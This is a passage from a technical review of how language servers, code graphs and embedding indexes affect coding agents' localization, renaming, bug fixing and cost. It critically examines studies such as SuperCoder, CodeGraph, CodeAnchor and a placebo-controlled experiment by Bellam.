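With the language server, Opus listed no false calls, but it used 19% more tokens. Each tool call used about the same number of tokens in both setups, but the server returned only positions, so Opus had to make more calls to read the surrounding code. Sonnet's F1 rose by 0.083 with 12% more tokens, and Haiku's rose by 0.013 with 7% fewer.

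The perfect precision is less impressive than it looks because pyright produced both the tool's output and the reference answers. Calls that pyright can't resolve, like the one through `getattr` in the example, are missing from both. If a model found such a call by text search, the correct result would be counted as an error and lower the model's precision.

Recall hardly changed between setups. Xu attributes the missing third to models not searching thoroughly enough, but this is doubtful because Opus, Sonnet and Haiku all had an F1 of exactly 0.706 with text search, despite differing greatly in ability. The answer key may instead include imports, which Pyright normally counts as references but which a model asked for calls would be right to leave out. For a function with four calls and two imports, a perfect list of calls would then have a recall of 0.67. One of the five functions is used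 only in its own file, where no import is necessary, and both tools scored 1.00 on it. Xu doesn't mention removing imports from the key. If they were in it, the models may have missed few real calls with either tool.

When free to choose, the three models used the language server for 45–57% of their searches, far more than they did on localization. Although the server returned precise information, Opus's final list was no better than with text search alone. It contained as many false calls and took more tokens to produce.

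### When names are ambiguous

The gain in precision depended on how common the function's name was. Xu repeated the task on two TypeScript projects. In remeda, where function names are distinctive, text search already had a precision of 1.00 and the server added nothing. In hono, where some functions have common names such as `html` and `stream`, text search had a precision of only 0.51. With the server, F1 rose from 0.451 to 0.697 and the model used 12% fewer tokens, probably because it had fewer irrelevant matches to check.

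The contrast is sharper within hono. For `decodeBase64`, text search had a precision of 1.00 and the language server brought no gain. For `parseAccept`, text search had a precision of 0.07 and the server raised F1 by 0.550. Xu suggests using text search for distinctive names and a language server for ambiguous ones.

Part of this pattern follows from how F1 is calculated. If the server's precision is always 1 and recall stays the same, F1 must rise most where text search was least precise. At a recall of 0.66, raising precision from 0.07 to 1.00 adds about 0.67 to F1, whichever tool is used.

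The result for `parseAccept` is also odd, since few programs would use that name for anything else. Xu says the names in hono collide with tests, among other things. If the answer key left out test files, real calls in the tests counted as errors, although anyone changing the function would want to see them. True ambiguity is a more plausible explanation for the low precision of `html` (0.18) and `stream` (0.25). The rule still makes sense, but these figures may exaggerate its benefit.

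### Renaming a function

Xu then tested whether better search results lead to better edits. Opus 4.8 had to rename six functions in the requests library, each appearing in two to six files. It found the places to change and then made the edits itself. An attempt failed if the library no longer loaded or if a text search found the old name anywhere.

| Tools | Success rate | Files fully converted |
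|---|---|---|
| Text search | 1.00 | 100% |
| Language server, positions only | 0.67 | 93.0% |
| Language server, with source lines | 0.83 | 95.8% |

The positions-only version failed three-quarters of the renames according to the paper's abstract, but one third according to its results table. The index was warm in both server setups. The third version attached two lines of code on either side of each reference. With those lines, Opus opened 3.2 files per attempt instead of 15.2 and used 19% fewer tokens. Returning source lines therefore looks like a clear improvement to the wrapper, since accuracy was no lower.

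The comparison with text search is weaker evidence. There were only six renames, so the success rates amount to about six, four and five successes. One function, `default_hooks`, seems to account for the whole gap between text search and the server with source lines. The server found all six real references to it, but the old name remained in a comment, which has no effect on how the program runs. If Xu had judged the renames only by whether the code worked, the server with source lines would probably have matched text search.

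An outdated comment is still worth fixing, and a single text search would have found it, but the agents with the language server had no text search. The agent with text search could run much the same check that Xu used to score it. Agents normally have both tools, but Xu reports no results for renames done with the two combined.

Xu also didn't give the model the server's own rename command, which returns every edit at once, so the model can't overlook a reference. The command would have left the comment unchanged, as OPENDEV's rename tool does, but a text search afterwards would catch that. The experiment shows that a list of references is a poor substitute for text search when the model makes each edit itself, but not that text search is the best way to rename a function, especially one with a name like `html`.

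### Fixing bugs

Renaming requires finding every use of a name, but many bug fixes don't. On six real bugs in the requests library, each confined to one file, Xu found success rates of 0.83 with text search, 0.58 with a free choice of tools and 0.75 with the server first. These rates fit 10, 7 and 9 successes in 12 attempts each, so the differences could easily be chance. None of the failures came from missing a reference.

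*SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training open models to write software, reports a much larger test. It added a language server to an agent that already had a shell and ran both versions on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax-M2.1's score rose from 68.4% to 70.4% and GLM-4.7's from 66.2% to 67.6%, gains of ten and seven tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs with the same setup can differ by more than that on this benchmark, so neither gain is convincing by itself. The average number of turns also fell, from 82.0 to 77.0 for MiniMax-M2.1 and from 97.3 to 94.4 for GLM-4.7.

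One task in *SWE-Master* shows how the language server can help. In xarray, a Python library for labelled data, the method `swap_dims` was supposed to return a new dataset but also changed the original. The agent followed definitions from one method to the next until it reached `to_index_variable`, which sometimes returned the original object instead of a copy. The agent fixed the bug in 57 steps. An agent without the language server failed after 91 steps, but it also ran in a different harness, which may explain part of the difference.

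Savings in time and money have been modest too. JetBrains' *We Gave Agents IDE-Native Search Tools. They Got Faster and Cheaper* (2026) compared shell search with the search tools in the company's code editors. With the editor tools, the median task took 79 seconds instead of 83, and total cost fell by 5.6%, from $44.17 to $41.67. The share of tasks that cost more than 50 cents fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The trial tested several search tools together, so it can't show how much of the savings came from resolving symbols.

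ReCodeAgent has language servers for six programming languages, and Ibrahimzada and colleagues tested it on 118 projects. They removed whole stages of the system, such as planning and validation, but never the language-server tools alone, so their results don't measure what those tools contributed. The agents rarely used the language-server tools for navigation. They requested a definition about 40 times and a symbol's documentation about 150 times, but called the tools for reading files, editing files and running shell commands roughly 15,000 times each.

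## Code graphs and search indexes

A language server looks up one symbol at a time. An index of the whole repository is built in advance, so an agent can search by topic or follow several links in one call. An embedding index stores fragments of code as vectors (lists of numbers) and finds fragments whose meaning is close to that of a query. A code graph stores files, classes and functions as nodes, with edges for containment, imports, calls and inheritance. Many products combine the two and add keyword search.

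### Building an index and keeping it current

SuperCoder, the agent that Bhola and colleagues tested, builds its index in four steps:

1. The parser tree-sitter turns each source file into a syntax tree.
2. An extractor walks the trees and collects definitions, identifiers and calls. The calls become the edges of a graph.
3. An embedding model converts each chunk of code into a vector.
4. A keyword index stores identifiers and other words, so that a search can rank exact matches with BM25.

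The second step is error-prone because syntax trees don't resolve names. *How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) resolves Python calls with jedi, a library that works out what names refer to. For C and C++, the paper matches calls to definitions by name alone, which can link a call to the wrong function. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool that records only calls it can verify, which avoids most false links but misses calls that go through features such as `getattr`.

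Splitting files into fixed-length chunks for indexing can cut a function in two or separate a method from its class (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026, *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*). *FastCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead indexes whole files, classes and functions. Its agent first sees only each item's signature (its name and parameters), description and length, and then decides which items to read in full.

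To search by meaning, the embedding model also converts the query into a vector $q$. The index returns the chunks whose vectors $c$ point in the most similar direction, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

A graph search needs a starting point. The tools that Sepidband and colleagues built find one by keyword, then rank the surrounding nodes with a random walk. The walk follows edges at random and, with probability $\alpha$ at each step, jumps back to a starting node. If $W$ holds the probabilities of moving between nodes and $s$ those of the starting nodes, the share of time $r$ that the walk spends at each node satisfies

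$$r=\alpha s+(1-\alpha)Wr$$

Nodes close to the start score highly. So do helper functions with many links, which can push the faulty function down the list.

An index goes out of date as soon as the agent edits a file. SuperCoder finds changes quickly with a Merkle tree, which stores a hash for each file and, for each folder, a hash computed from the hashes inside it. If the top hash is unchanged, so is the repository. Otherwise, the program checks inside only the folders whose hashes have changed and re-indexes the affected chunks. As with cached lists of references, an edit can also affect entries for files that haven't changed.

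Lin and colleagues built a graph in 7 seconds for a project of 73,000 lines and in 133 seconds for Django, which has 367,000 lines. A graph also needs ongoing maintenance. Jarmak mentions generated code, files that parse only partially, and the need to test that the index still matches the repository, and advises against building a graph that nobody will maintain.

### One bug, three kinds of search

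Django lets developers write converters, which translate part of a web address into a value. If a converter raises `Http404`, meaning that the page doesn't exist, Django's debug mode should show a detailed "not found" page. In the task django-11620 it crashes instead. The fault is in `technical_404_response`, the function that builds the page:

```python
try:
    resolver_match = resolve(request.path)
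except Resolver404:
    ...
```

The function looks up the address a second time, so the converter raises `Http404` again. The `except` line catches only `Resolver404`, a narrower type of error, so it misses the `Http404`. Catching `Http404` fixes this.

| Search | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | `resolve` | 83 matches |
| Embeddings | "debug page crashes when a URL converter raises Http404" | Fragments close in meaning, probably including `technical_404_response`, whose description mentions a "technical 404 error response" |
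| Graph | Neighbours of `technical_404_response` | Its caller, `response_for_exception`, and the functions it calls, which lead to the code that runs converters |

The keyword result comes from a run by Lin and colleagues, while the embedding result is only an illustration. Keyword search depends heavily on the word chosen, and a search for `technical_404` would have led almost straight to the fault. Embedding search doesn't require the right word, but it is a poor way to find the parent of a particular class, which takes an exact match. In a large repository, it can also return many fragments with similar wording.

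A code graph can lead an agent only to code that its edges connect. Sepidband and colleagues describe two Linux kernel bugs, one where the call graph helped and one where it failed. In the first, the system froze while copying files to a network drive, and the fault was two layers below the code where the symptom appeared. The call graph led the agent to the right file, which an agent with ordinary tools failed to find in 42 actions. In the second, a Wi-Fi card hung when the computer went to sleep. The driver doesn't load its firmware through a direct call, so the graph led to power-management code, while a keyword search ranked the right file first. Graphs of source code also omit most configuration files, and they can't point to a file that doesn't exist yet.

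Because of these weaknesses, many tools combine methods. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), a text pattern can select candidates before embeddings rank them. *Codebase-Memory* (2026) reports that a graph used a tenth as many tokens as file exploration. File exploration did better on questions that required the full source, because the graph stored relationships but not the code.

### The first agents to search by structure

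*AutoCodeRover* (Zhang and Fan, 2024) gave a model seven search commands, most of which looked up classes and methods in syntax trees. In one task, the agent had to improve a Django error message. It searched a class for a method called `clean`, found none, and identified the right method, `to_python`, from the class outline that another search returned. AutoCodeRover resolved 19% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.43. *LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) stored a graph linking directories, files, classes and functions by containment, imports, calls and inheritance. One tool searched for items by keyword, another followed chosen types of link for a chosen number of steps, and a third returned an item's code. With an open model trained for the job, LocAgent reached 92.7% accuracy in finding files, at about 86% lower cost than commercial models with comparable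 results.

### SuperCoder with and without its index

Bhola and colleagues ran SuperCoder with and without its index, changing nothing else. The index gives the model two tools. `codebase_search` takes a plain-language question and returns a ranked list of code chunks, and `codebase_graph` takes a symbol and returns its callers and callees. For comparison, they also ran OpenCode, an open-source agent that relies on text search and reading files. All three setups used Claude Opus 4.7 on the same 91 tasks, with three runs each.

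| | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Correct file among the first five | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Turns per task | 28.3 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
| Cost per task | $1.15 | $1.19 | $1.32 |
| Cost per solved task | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

The evidence that the index raised SuperCoder's resolve rate is convincing (p = 0.003). The study ran ten such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, but this result would remain significant under the strictest common correction. SuperCoder's gain over OpenCode is less certain (p = 0.087). Without its index, SuperCoder did slightly worse than OpenCode, so the index may have partly compensated for weaknesses elsewhere in the harness.

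Bhola and colleagues work for SuperAGI, which makes SuperCoder. They removed both tools together, so the result doesn't separate the effects of embeddings, keyword ranking and the call graph. The costs appear to cover only calls to the language model, not the service that runs the index.

The localization figures are harder to accept. Without its index, SuperCoder still had `grep`, as OpenCode did in effect, yet it scored 31 points lower on localization while resolving only 3.4 points fewer tasks. This may be due to the scoring method, which takes the first five file paths in the agent's log, counting paths in text-search results but ignoring those that the index tools return. A `grep` result is just as much a mere pointer until the agent opens the file, which is the stated reason for ignoring index results. A broad text search can fill all five places with wrong files, while an agent that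 starts with the index still has all five free when it opens its first file. The true difference in localization is probably smaller than 40 points.

The breakdown by language fits this suspicion. On the Python tasks, localization rose from 42.4% to 82.9%, but the resolve rate rose only from 45.5% to 47.6%. Most of the overall gain came from Go tasks, where the resolve rate rose from 29.9% to 47.1%. Bhola and colleagues suggest that an index helps most when a fix spans several files. The localization scores support this, but the resolve rate rose by 11.4 points for fixes to one file and by only 5.8 for fixes to three or more. These groups have only 18 to 46 tasks each, so neither pattern is certain.

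### CodeGraph and the cost of long results

Agents often retrieve code that they have already seen. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, counted a retrieval of five or more lines as repeated if an earlier one had already returned all of it. Repeated retrievals occurred on 64–92% of tasks, depending on the agent, and made up 5–11% of the cost. (The study also covers repeated scripts and tests.)

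In Claude Code, half of the repeated reads involved a subagent, a separate model session that explores the code for the main agent. Because the subagent returns a summary, the main agent may have to read the same code again before editing it. mini-SWE-agent has no subagents, but it often printed a whole file and then printed part of it again to get line numbers, or reread a passage to check that an edit had worked. In one run, it reread a passage 172 steps after first seeing it, during a long and confused debugging loop.

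An index that returns complete functions should reduce this waste. Hu and colleagues tested CodeGraph, a popular open-source index, in Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent with three different models. They prompted the agents to use CodeGraph as their main way of finding and reading symbols. Each of the four agents worked on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-bench Pro, which makes eight settings, though CodeGraph ran on only 87 of the Pro tasks. They also ran each agent three times without CodeGraph to measure run-to-run noise, and called a change robust only if it was large compared with that noise.

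CodeGraph did not robustly reduce cost in any setting, and it robustly raised cost in four, by 8.39% to 28.14%. The resolve rate hardly changed except in one setting, where it rose by 5.3 points for mini-SWE-agent with Qwen-3.5 Plus. The figures for Claude Code on the Verified tasks show how the money was spent. The figures without CodeGraph are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

| Average per task | Without CodeGraph | With CodeGraph |
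|---|---|---|
| Calls to the main model, Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Calls to the subagent's model, Haiku 4.5 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary retrievals | 15.5 | 7.2 |
| CodeGraph queries | – | 2.2 |
| Repeated retrievals | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Total tokens | 0.93 million | 0.91 million |
| Cost | $0.55 | $0.60 |

Repeated retrieval fell by 84%, as hoped, but largely because Claude Code stopped using its subagent, which had been the main cause of the repetition.

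CodeGraph queries also returned long results, averaging 5,199 tokens against 313 for other retrievals. At 2.23 queries per task, they added about 11,600 tokens. The agent made 8.3 fewer ordinary retrievals per task, but at 313 tokens each, those would have returned only about 2,600 tokens. Total token use still fell slightly because the agent made a fifth fewer model calls, and each call resends the history.

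Cost rose because all the work now went to the more expensive model. Sonnet 4.6 costs three times as much per token as Haiku 4.5. Suppose Haiku had handled a share $f$ of the tokens. Moving that share to Sonnet while using 1.7% fewer tokens multiplies the cost by

$$\frac{0.983}{1-\tfrac{2}{3}f}$$

The observed 8.3% rise in cost fits an $f$ of about 14%. That is plausible because Haiku had made 19% of the model calls, though the formula ignores discounts for repeated text. This rise was within the noise. On the Pro tasks, where Haiku calls fell from 11 per task to zero, cost rose by 12.2%, and that result was robust. A harness that let the subagent query the graph might avoid this increase.

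In mini-SWE-agent, CodeGraph's effect on cost depended on whether the model used it instead of ordinary retrieval or in addition to it. On the Verified tasks, MiniMax-M3 made 6.75 CodeGraph queries per task but cut its other retrievals by only 3%, and cost rose by 28%. Sonnet 4.6 cut its other retrievals by a third, which roughly offset the cost of CodeGraph's longer results.

The agents made little deliberate use of the graph. Between 54% and 99% of their queries were for source code, and at most about 7% were for callers, callees or the effects of a change. Claude Code still saw callers because CodeGraph included them with the source code it returned. The trial is therefore a fair test of CodeGraph as a way to read code, but it provides only weak evidence about following links in the graph.

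### CodeAnchor writes the links into the code

Lin and colleagues first offered an agent an optional call-graph tool on 20 tasks, but the agent mostly kept using `grep`. So they built CodeAnchor, which writes the graph's links into the source files as comments before the agent starts. In the ten-line username program, the comment above `is_valid` would read `# used by: register`. A text search for `register` would then also find that comment, and a model that opened `is_valid` could see what calls it. *LARGER* (2026) also gives the agent links through its ordinary text search.

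The agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.1-codex, and its only job was to name the files and functions to change. The prompt didn't mention the comments. The agent's top five functions included every correct one in 85.4% of 274 SWE-bench Lite tasks, up from 83.2%, a gain of six tasks. Tool calls fell from 35.3 to 33.7 per task, while input tokens rose by 9.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was 1.2 points.

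Lin and colleagues put more weight on stability. They ran both versions ten times on 50 of the Lite tasks, and the standard deviation of the score fell from 4.3 points to 2.2. (The paper says that variance roughly halved, but variance is the square of the standard deviation and fell by more.) Results on individual tasks became only slightly steadier, with average variance falling from 0.0726 to 0.0626. If tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of a 50-task score should be

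$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0726}{50}}\approx 0.038\quad\text{before, and}\quad\sqrt{\frac{0.0626}{50}}\approx 0.035\quad\text{after}$$

which is a fall from 3.8 points to 3.5. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so much of the halving may be chance. A developer who runs the agent once on one bug should expect the smaller improvement.

The gain in accuracy has a reported p-value of 0.041. With a net gain of six tasks, a p-value that low means that results got worse on at most one task. That is surprising, because the variance above implies that two runs of the unmodified agent would disagree on about 7 of the 50 tasks. The repeated runs are better evidence, and show a gain of 3.6 points (95% interval 0.8 to 6.8) when the agent may name ten functions. This gain may not hold for the full benchmark, because the 50 tasks were chosen to include those on which the two versions had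 disagreed.

Better localization seems to have led to more successful repairs. Lin and colleagues took the 80 Verified tasks on which the two versions named different functions and gave each version's list to the same repair agent. The agent fixed 48 tasks with the lists from the annotated code and 38 with the others. The ten additional repairs are a gain of 2 percentage points across all 500 tasks.

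Adding more links didn't help much. Adding comments about configuration and data flow left accuracy on Lite unchanged and raised input tokens to 30.5% above the baseline. Listing only callers made the agent slightly less accurate than the baseline on Lite, but slightly more accurate on Verified than the full set of links did. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to larger projects in Verified, where widely used helper functions clutter the search results. This explanation is doubtful because both benchmarks draw on nearly the same dozen projects.

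On django-11620, the comments helped the agent find eight relevant items instead of three, but its input rose from 222,000 tokens to 443,000. The agent found `technical_404_response`, the function that needed fixing, both with and without the comments.

The same paper compares Codex, without the comments, with LocAgent on the 274 Lite tasks, using the same model for both. LocAgent put every correct function in its top five on 59.5% of tasks, 23.7 points behind Codex. Having a graph was not enough to make LocAgent competitive with a good agent that relied on text search. The comparison doesn't show whether the graph itself did harm, because the agents also had different prompts, tools and control loops.

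### Why the results disagree

Some of the results only seem to conflict, because the trials measured different things. CodeAnchor's main test covered only localization, and the CodeGraph study was mainly about cost. The token counts aren't comparable either. Bhola and colleagues report about 10,000 tokens per task over 28 turns, or 360 per turn, which must leave out most of the text the harness resends. Hu and colleagues count 0.9 to 1.7 million tokens per task for Claude Code.

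Two of the trials conflict on resolve rate, though. SuperCoder gained about 8 points from its index. Claude Code's resolve rate changed by −0.8 and +1.9 points with CodeGraph, and the noise was low enough that an 8-point gain would have been visible. The baselines may explain part of the difference. SuperCoder was a fairly weak agent without its index, while Claude Code already had good search tools, which left less room for improvement. Codex had even less room in the CodeAnchor trial, because it already found every correct function on 83% of the Lite tasks.

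SuperCoder's index also includes embeddings, which CodeGraph's description doesn't mention, and they may be what helped. Embeddings did well in a comparison by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, which used 720 questions about 15 Python projects and a model to grade the answers. An agent with an embedding index answered 65.2% of the questions correctly. An agent that sent a subagent to explore with text search managed 46.2%, and each of its correct answers cost more than twice as much. Without Gemini 3 Flash, one of the four models used, the gap shrinks from 19 points to about 9. In addition, 41.8% of the second agent's failures occurred in the hand-off between the main agent and the subagent. The study had no agent that searched the text directly, so some of the gap probably reflects the hand-off rather than the lack of an index.

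Sepidband and colleagues found that the type of task also matters. They gave Claude Code, running Haiku 4.5, five kinds of map in turn: one each for syntax trees, calls, imports and documentation, and one that combined all four.

| Task | Success with ordinary tools | Success with the five maps | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty file in the Linux kernel | 71.7% | 75.7–82.9% | −39% to −25% |
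| Fix issues from SWE-bench Pro | 49.0% | 44.3–50.6% | −26% to −17% |
| Fix security flaws | 28.9% | 25.3–34.3% | −10% to +2% |
| Write a test that reproduces a bug | 44.7% | 37.9–47.8% | +1% to +12% |

The Linux task counts as a success if the right file is among the first ten the agent names. All five maps improved results on this task, and the combined map helped most. On the other tasks, some results were above the baseline and some below, but most of these differences could be noise because each task was run only once. In 100 of the 124 cases where an agent with a map failed a SWE-bench Pro task that the plain agent had solved, it made the wrong fix in the right file. Better search can't correct these mistakes, which is one reason large gains in localization lead to small gains in resolve rate.

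Differences in setup may explain why the token savings on SWE-bench Pro seem to contradict the CodeGraph trial, which used the same agent and benchmark. Sepidband and colleagues gave Claude Code only file, search and shell tools, so the maps could not replace a cheap subagent. On the repair tasks, they also required the agent to query the map once before reading files. The agents then read 8 or 9 files per task instead of 13. Some of the saving may come from the instruction to search first, whatever the map contained. None of these trials included a placebo, such as a map with false links, to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the map's contents.

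## Is it the information that helps?

The usual case for structural tools, such as a code graph or an embedding index, has four premises:

1. The model lacks knowledge of how the repository fits together.
2. The tools supply that knowledge.
3. The model acts on what the tools return.
4. An agent that finds the right code more often writes better patches.

A higher score with the tools doesn't establish all four premises, because the tools might help only by prompting the agent to search before it answers. A placebo can test for this, and Bellam used one in a 2026 study of the first three.

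### A placebo for search tools

Bellam tested nine open-weight models: six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Gemma 4. The agent read an issue, explored the repository for up to 30 turns and submitted a ranked list of functions to change. In the main runs, it did not write a patch. A run succeeded only if the first ten entries included every function that the developers' fix changed.

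Each model made five runs per condition on 500 SWE-bench tasks that were not used to develop the experiment. Bellam pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses, tests and success criteria before the runs. This makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

The baseline agent had text search, file reading and directory listings. Other versions added either an embedding search, which returned the ten definitions closest in meaning to a query, or a pair of graph tools. One graph tool looked up a definition by name, and the other listed everything within one or two links of a definition. The full set included all of these tools.

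The placebo tools had the same names, descriptions and output format as the full set, but the embedding and graph tools returned only random definitions from the same repository. A search for code that handles missing pages might return a function that formats dates. Text search still worked normally. The difference between the full set and the placebo is therefore the effect of the information, and the difference between the placebo and the baseline is the effect of merely having the tools.

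### What models find without help

A model that sees only the issue text can sometimes name the right functions. Qwen3-32B did so on 16.1% of tasks, compared with 28.9% when it had text search. Memorization could explain this result, since the tasks date from 2012 to 2023. But on tasks created after every model's release, Qwen3-4B still named the right functions from the issue text alone 17.7% of the time, so the issues must often identify the function at fault.

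On those newer tasks, text search raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 12 points, from 20.7% to 32.8%, but raised Qwen3-4B's by only one point, to 18.7%. The larger model was better at finding code with ordinary tools. With text search alone, it came across the right code in 63% of runs, compared with 27–37% for the small models.

In an earlier exploratory study, Bellam also looked for knowledge of the repository inside the models, by training a probe, a simple classifier, on their internal activations. The probe had to predict whether one function calls another in a file that the model has just read. For Qwen3-4B, it ranked a true call above a false one 68–74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Checking whether the second function's name appears in the first one's code was right about 99% of the time. For functions two calls apart, the probe's score was only 57%. A simple probe can miss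 knowledge stored in a more complex form, but these results give no sign that the models build a map of the repository as they read.

So the models do seem to lack the repository's structure, but a capable one can find much of what it needs with text search.

### What the tools added

The table shows accuracy with text search and the gain from each set of tools, in percentage points. An asterisk marks gains that did not pass the study's statistical test, which corrects for all 27 comparisons.

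| Model | Text search only | Gain from embedding search | Gain from graph tools | Gain from the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | +6.9 | +3.2 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9% | +10.0 | +2.3* | +7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% | +10.4 | +7.8 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | +7.2 | +4.4 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.2% | +3.7 | +2.8* | +7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | +3.2 | +1.8* | +2.6* |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 14.6% | +6.4 | +4.0 | +8.1 |
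| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.8% | +5.6 | +3.2 | +6.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21.6% | −0.9* | −1.2* | +1.2* |

The full set of tools nearly doubled Qwen3-4B's accuracy. Qwen3-32B's gain of 2.6 points was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), although its gain from embedding search alone was significant. Gemma 4 12B submitted no answer in 55% of its runs, so its results are weak evidence about the tools. On average, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B gained 6.3 points more than Qwen3-32B (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). Xu's small experiments also suggested that such tools help weaker models most, but this result is stronger evidence.

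The real tools beat the placebo for every model except Gemma 4 12B. For most models, accuracy with the placebo was within 1.1 points of accuracy with text search alone. Having extra tools and reading their output therefore made almost no difference unless the output was relevant.

The placebo's random output lowered accuracy for two small models, by 2.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.4 points for Gemma 4 E2B. Gemma 4 E2B scored 12.5 points higher with the real tools than with the placebo, but only 8.1 points higher than with text search, so a trial that compared the real tools only with the placebo would have overstated their benefit to this model by about half. For a model like this, a search tool that returns poor results can be worse than none.

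A test from the exploratory study also suggests that the content of the search results matters. Bellam gave Qwen3-8B a cruder embedding model, which cut the share of searches that returned one of the right functions from 32% to 16%. Accuracy fell from 26.3% to 21.2%, still well above the 12.8% with text search alone. This was a single run on about 160 tasks, and the fall in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

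### The index did more than the graph

Most of the information that helped was not structural. Embedding search alone did at least as well as the full set of tools for five of the six Qwen3 models, while Qwen3-14B gained much more from the full set. The graph tools helped most of the small models when they were the only addition, but adding them to embedding search brought no measurable improvement for most models.

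The exploratory study suggests why. Bellam counted the links in the code graph between the definitions that an issue mentions and those that need to change. When the issue named the definition to change, the graph tools raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 22 points over text search, and embedding search raised it by 16. When that definition was three or more links away, the graph tools added 2 points and embedding search added 9. The graph worked mainly as a way to look up names here, although it should be most useful for distant code.

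Both the tool and the models contributed to this. The harness cut off tool output at 4,000 characters, which truncated about two-thirds of the neighbour lists. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B followed a link from one list of neighbours to the next in only 12–14% of runs. LocAgent reported that its graph agent coped best with distant code, but that agent used larger models and a tool that returned condensed summaries. Bellam's result is therefore evidence against this particular design, and perhaps against giving small models raw lists of links.

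The ranking of the tools also depends on the exact model. A different release of Qwen3-4B, which Bellam used in the exploratory study, gained 8.1 points from the graph tools and nothing from embedding search. The model called embedding search in only 43% of the runs where it was available. A developer choosing between the two kinds of tool would need to test both with the model that will use them.

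### Seeing the answer and using it

Bellam's results did not support the idea, sometimes suggested by makers of structural tools, that a small, cheap model with good tools can replace a large one. Bellam compared Qwen3-4B with the full set of tools against Qwen3-32B with text search on 1,250 tasks. To pass, the small model had to be no more than 5 points worse, allowing for statistical error. It was 4.6 points worse, but the error margin extended to 6.0, so it did not pass. The gap also depended on the prompt's wording. In a separate check, it was 7.4 points with the main prompt, and 4.3 and 0.4 points with two paraphrases.

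To find out why the small model fell short, Bellam split localization into exposure, where the right code appears in a tool's output, and conversion, where the model then includes that code in its answer. Logs alone can't measure conversion fairly, because the tasks on which an agent sees the right code are probably easier to begin with.

So Bellam had the harness add a scripted text search, with ten lines of results, before the agent's first turn. In one version, the results included the first line of each function that had to change (up to three), mixed with random definitions. In the control version, all ten lines were random definitions.

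The injected lines matter only in runs where the agent would otherwise have missed the code. Let $u_t$ be the share of control runs on task $t$ in which the right code never appeared, and let $d_t$ be the rise in accuracy when the harness injects it. The conversion rate $c$ is the slope of the relation

$$d_t\approx c\,u_t$$

For example, if the agent misses the code in 80% of control runs and the injection raises accuracy by 16 percentage points, the conversion rate is 0.16/0.8, or 0.2.

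Qwen3-1.7B used a shown answer at a rate of 0.09, Qwen3-4B at 0.24 and Qwen3-32B at 0.40. Even the 32B model usually failed to use the answer. The hint was weak, though, because the answer was one line in ten and nothing marked it as correct.

Bellam attributes the smaller gain at 32B to the model already finding the code in most runs, which leaves less for the tools to reveal. Small models have more to gain from seeing the code, but they usually fail to use it. This is consistent with the 4B model not matching the 32B model.

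The conversion rates can't account for the whole gain, though. Qwen3-1.7B missed the right code in at most 73% of its runs with text search. If the tools had revealed it in all of those runs, a conversion rate of 0.09 would have added 6.6 points, which is less than the measured gain of 7.7.

The form of the output probably explains part of the difference. The injected lines looked like ordinary text-search results, so the model had to work out a function's full name from them, whereas the structural tools print that name ready to copy. With text search, 44% of Qwen3-4B's runs contained at least one valid location, compared with 83% with the full set. Among runs with a valid location, the gains shrank to 2–3 points, and only Qwen3-14B's remained significant.

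Bellam replies that the placebo printed names in the same format and still didn't help. But this shows only that copying a random name is useless, and copying the right one could still account for some of the benefit. A better answer is that all nine models also named the right files more often, by 15.2 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B. Easier copying is unlikely to explain those gains, because ordinary text search prints file paths too.

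Some of the decline at 32B may instead come from the larger model not calling the tools, as happened with Opus in Xu's localization test. Qwen3-14B was almost exactly as accurate as Qwen3-32B with text search, yet it gained nearly three times as much from the full set of tools. In the exploratory study, the 14B model called embedding search in 95% of the runs where it was available, and the 32B model in 44%.

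The gains held up on the newer tasks and when the agent worked through a shell. Letting the model reason at length before acting, an option that was off in most runs, cut the gain from 10.1 to 5.2 points for Qwen3-4B and from 7.3 to 4.8 for Qwen3-14B. No model in the study had more than about 32 billion parameters, but the gain does not necessarily vanish in larger ones. SuperCoder, running a far stronger model, also resolved more tasks with its index.

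### The right function but the wrong patch

SuperCoder's index raised its localization score far more than its resolve rate. In Bellam's exploratory study, Qwen3-8B tried to fix 160 tasks. It resolved 6 using locations it had found earlier with text search, 13 using those it had found with the full set of tools, and 26 when Bellam supplied the right functions. Qwen3-8B fixed about a quarter of the tasks it had localized correctly and 1–2% of the others. The comparison somewhat favours the tools, because the repair step accepted only exact identifiers.

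Better repair systems also fail often when given the location of the code to fix. *Beyond Localization* (2026) gave three of them the true location for each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, and none resolved half. With GPT-4.1, Agentless improved from 74 resolved tasks to 109, and KGCompass from 55 to 126. These are large gains, but both systems also failed a few tasks that they had solved without the location.

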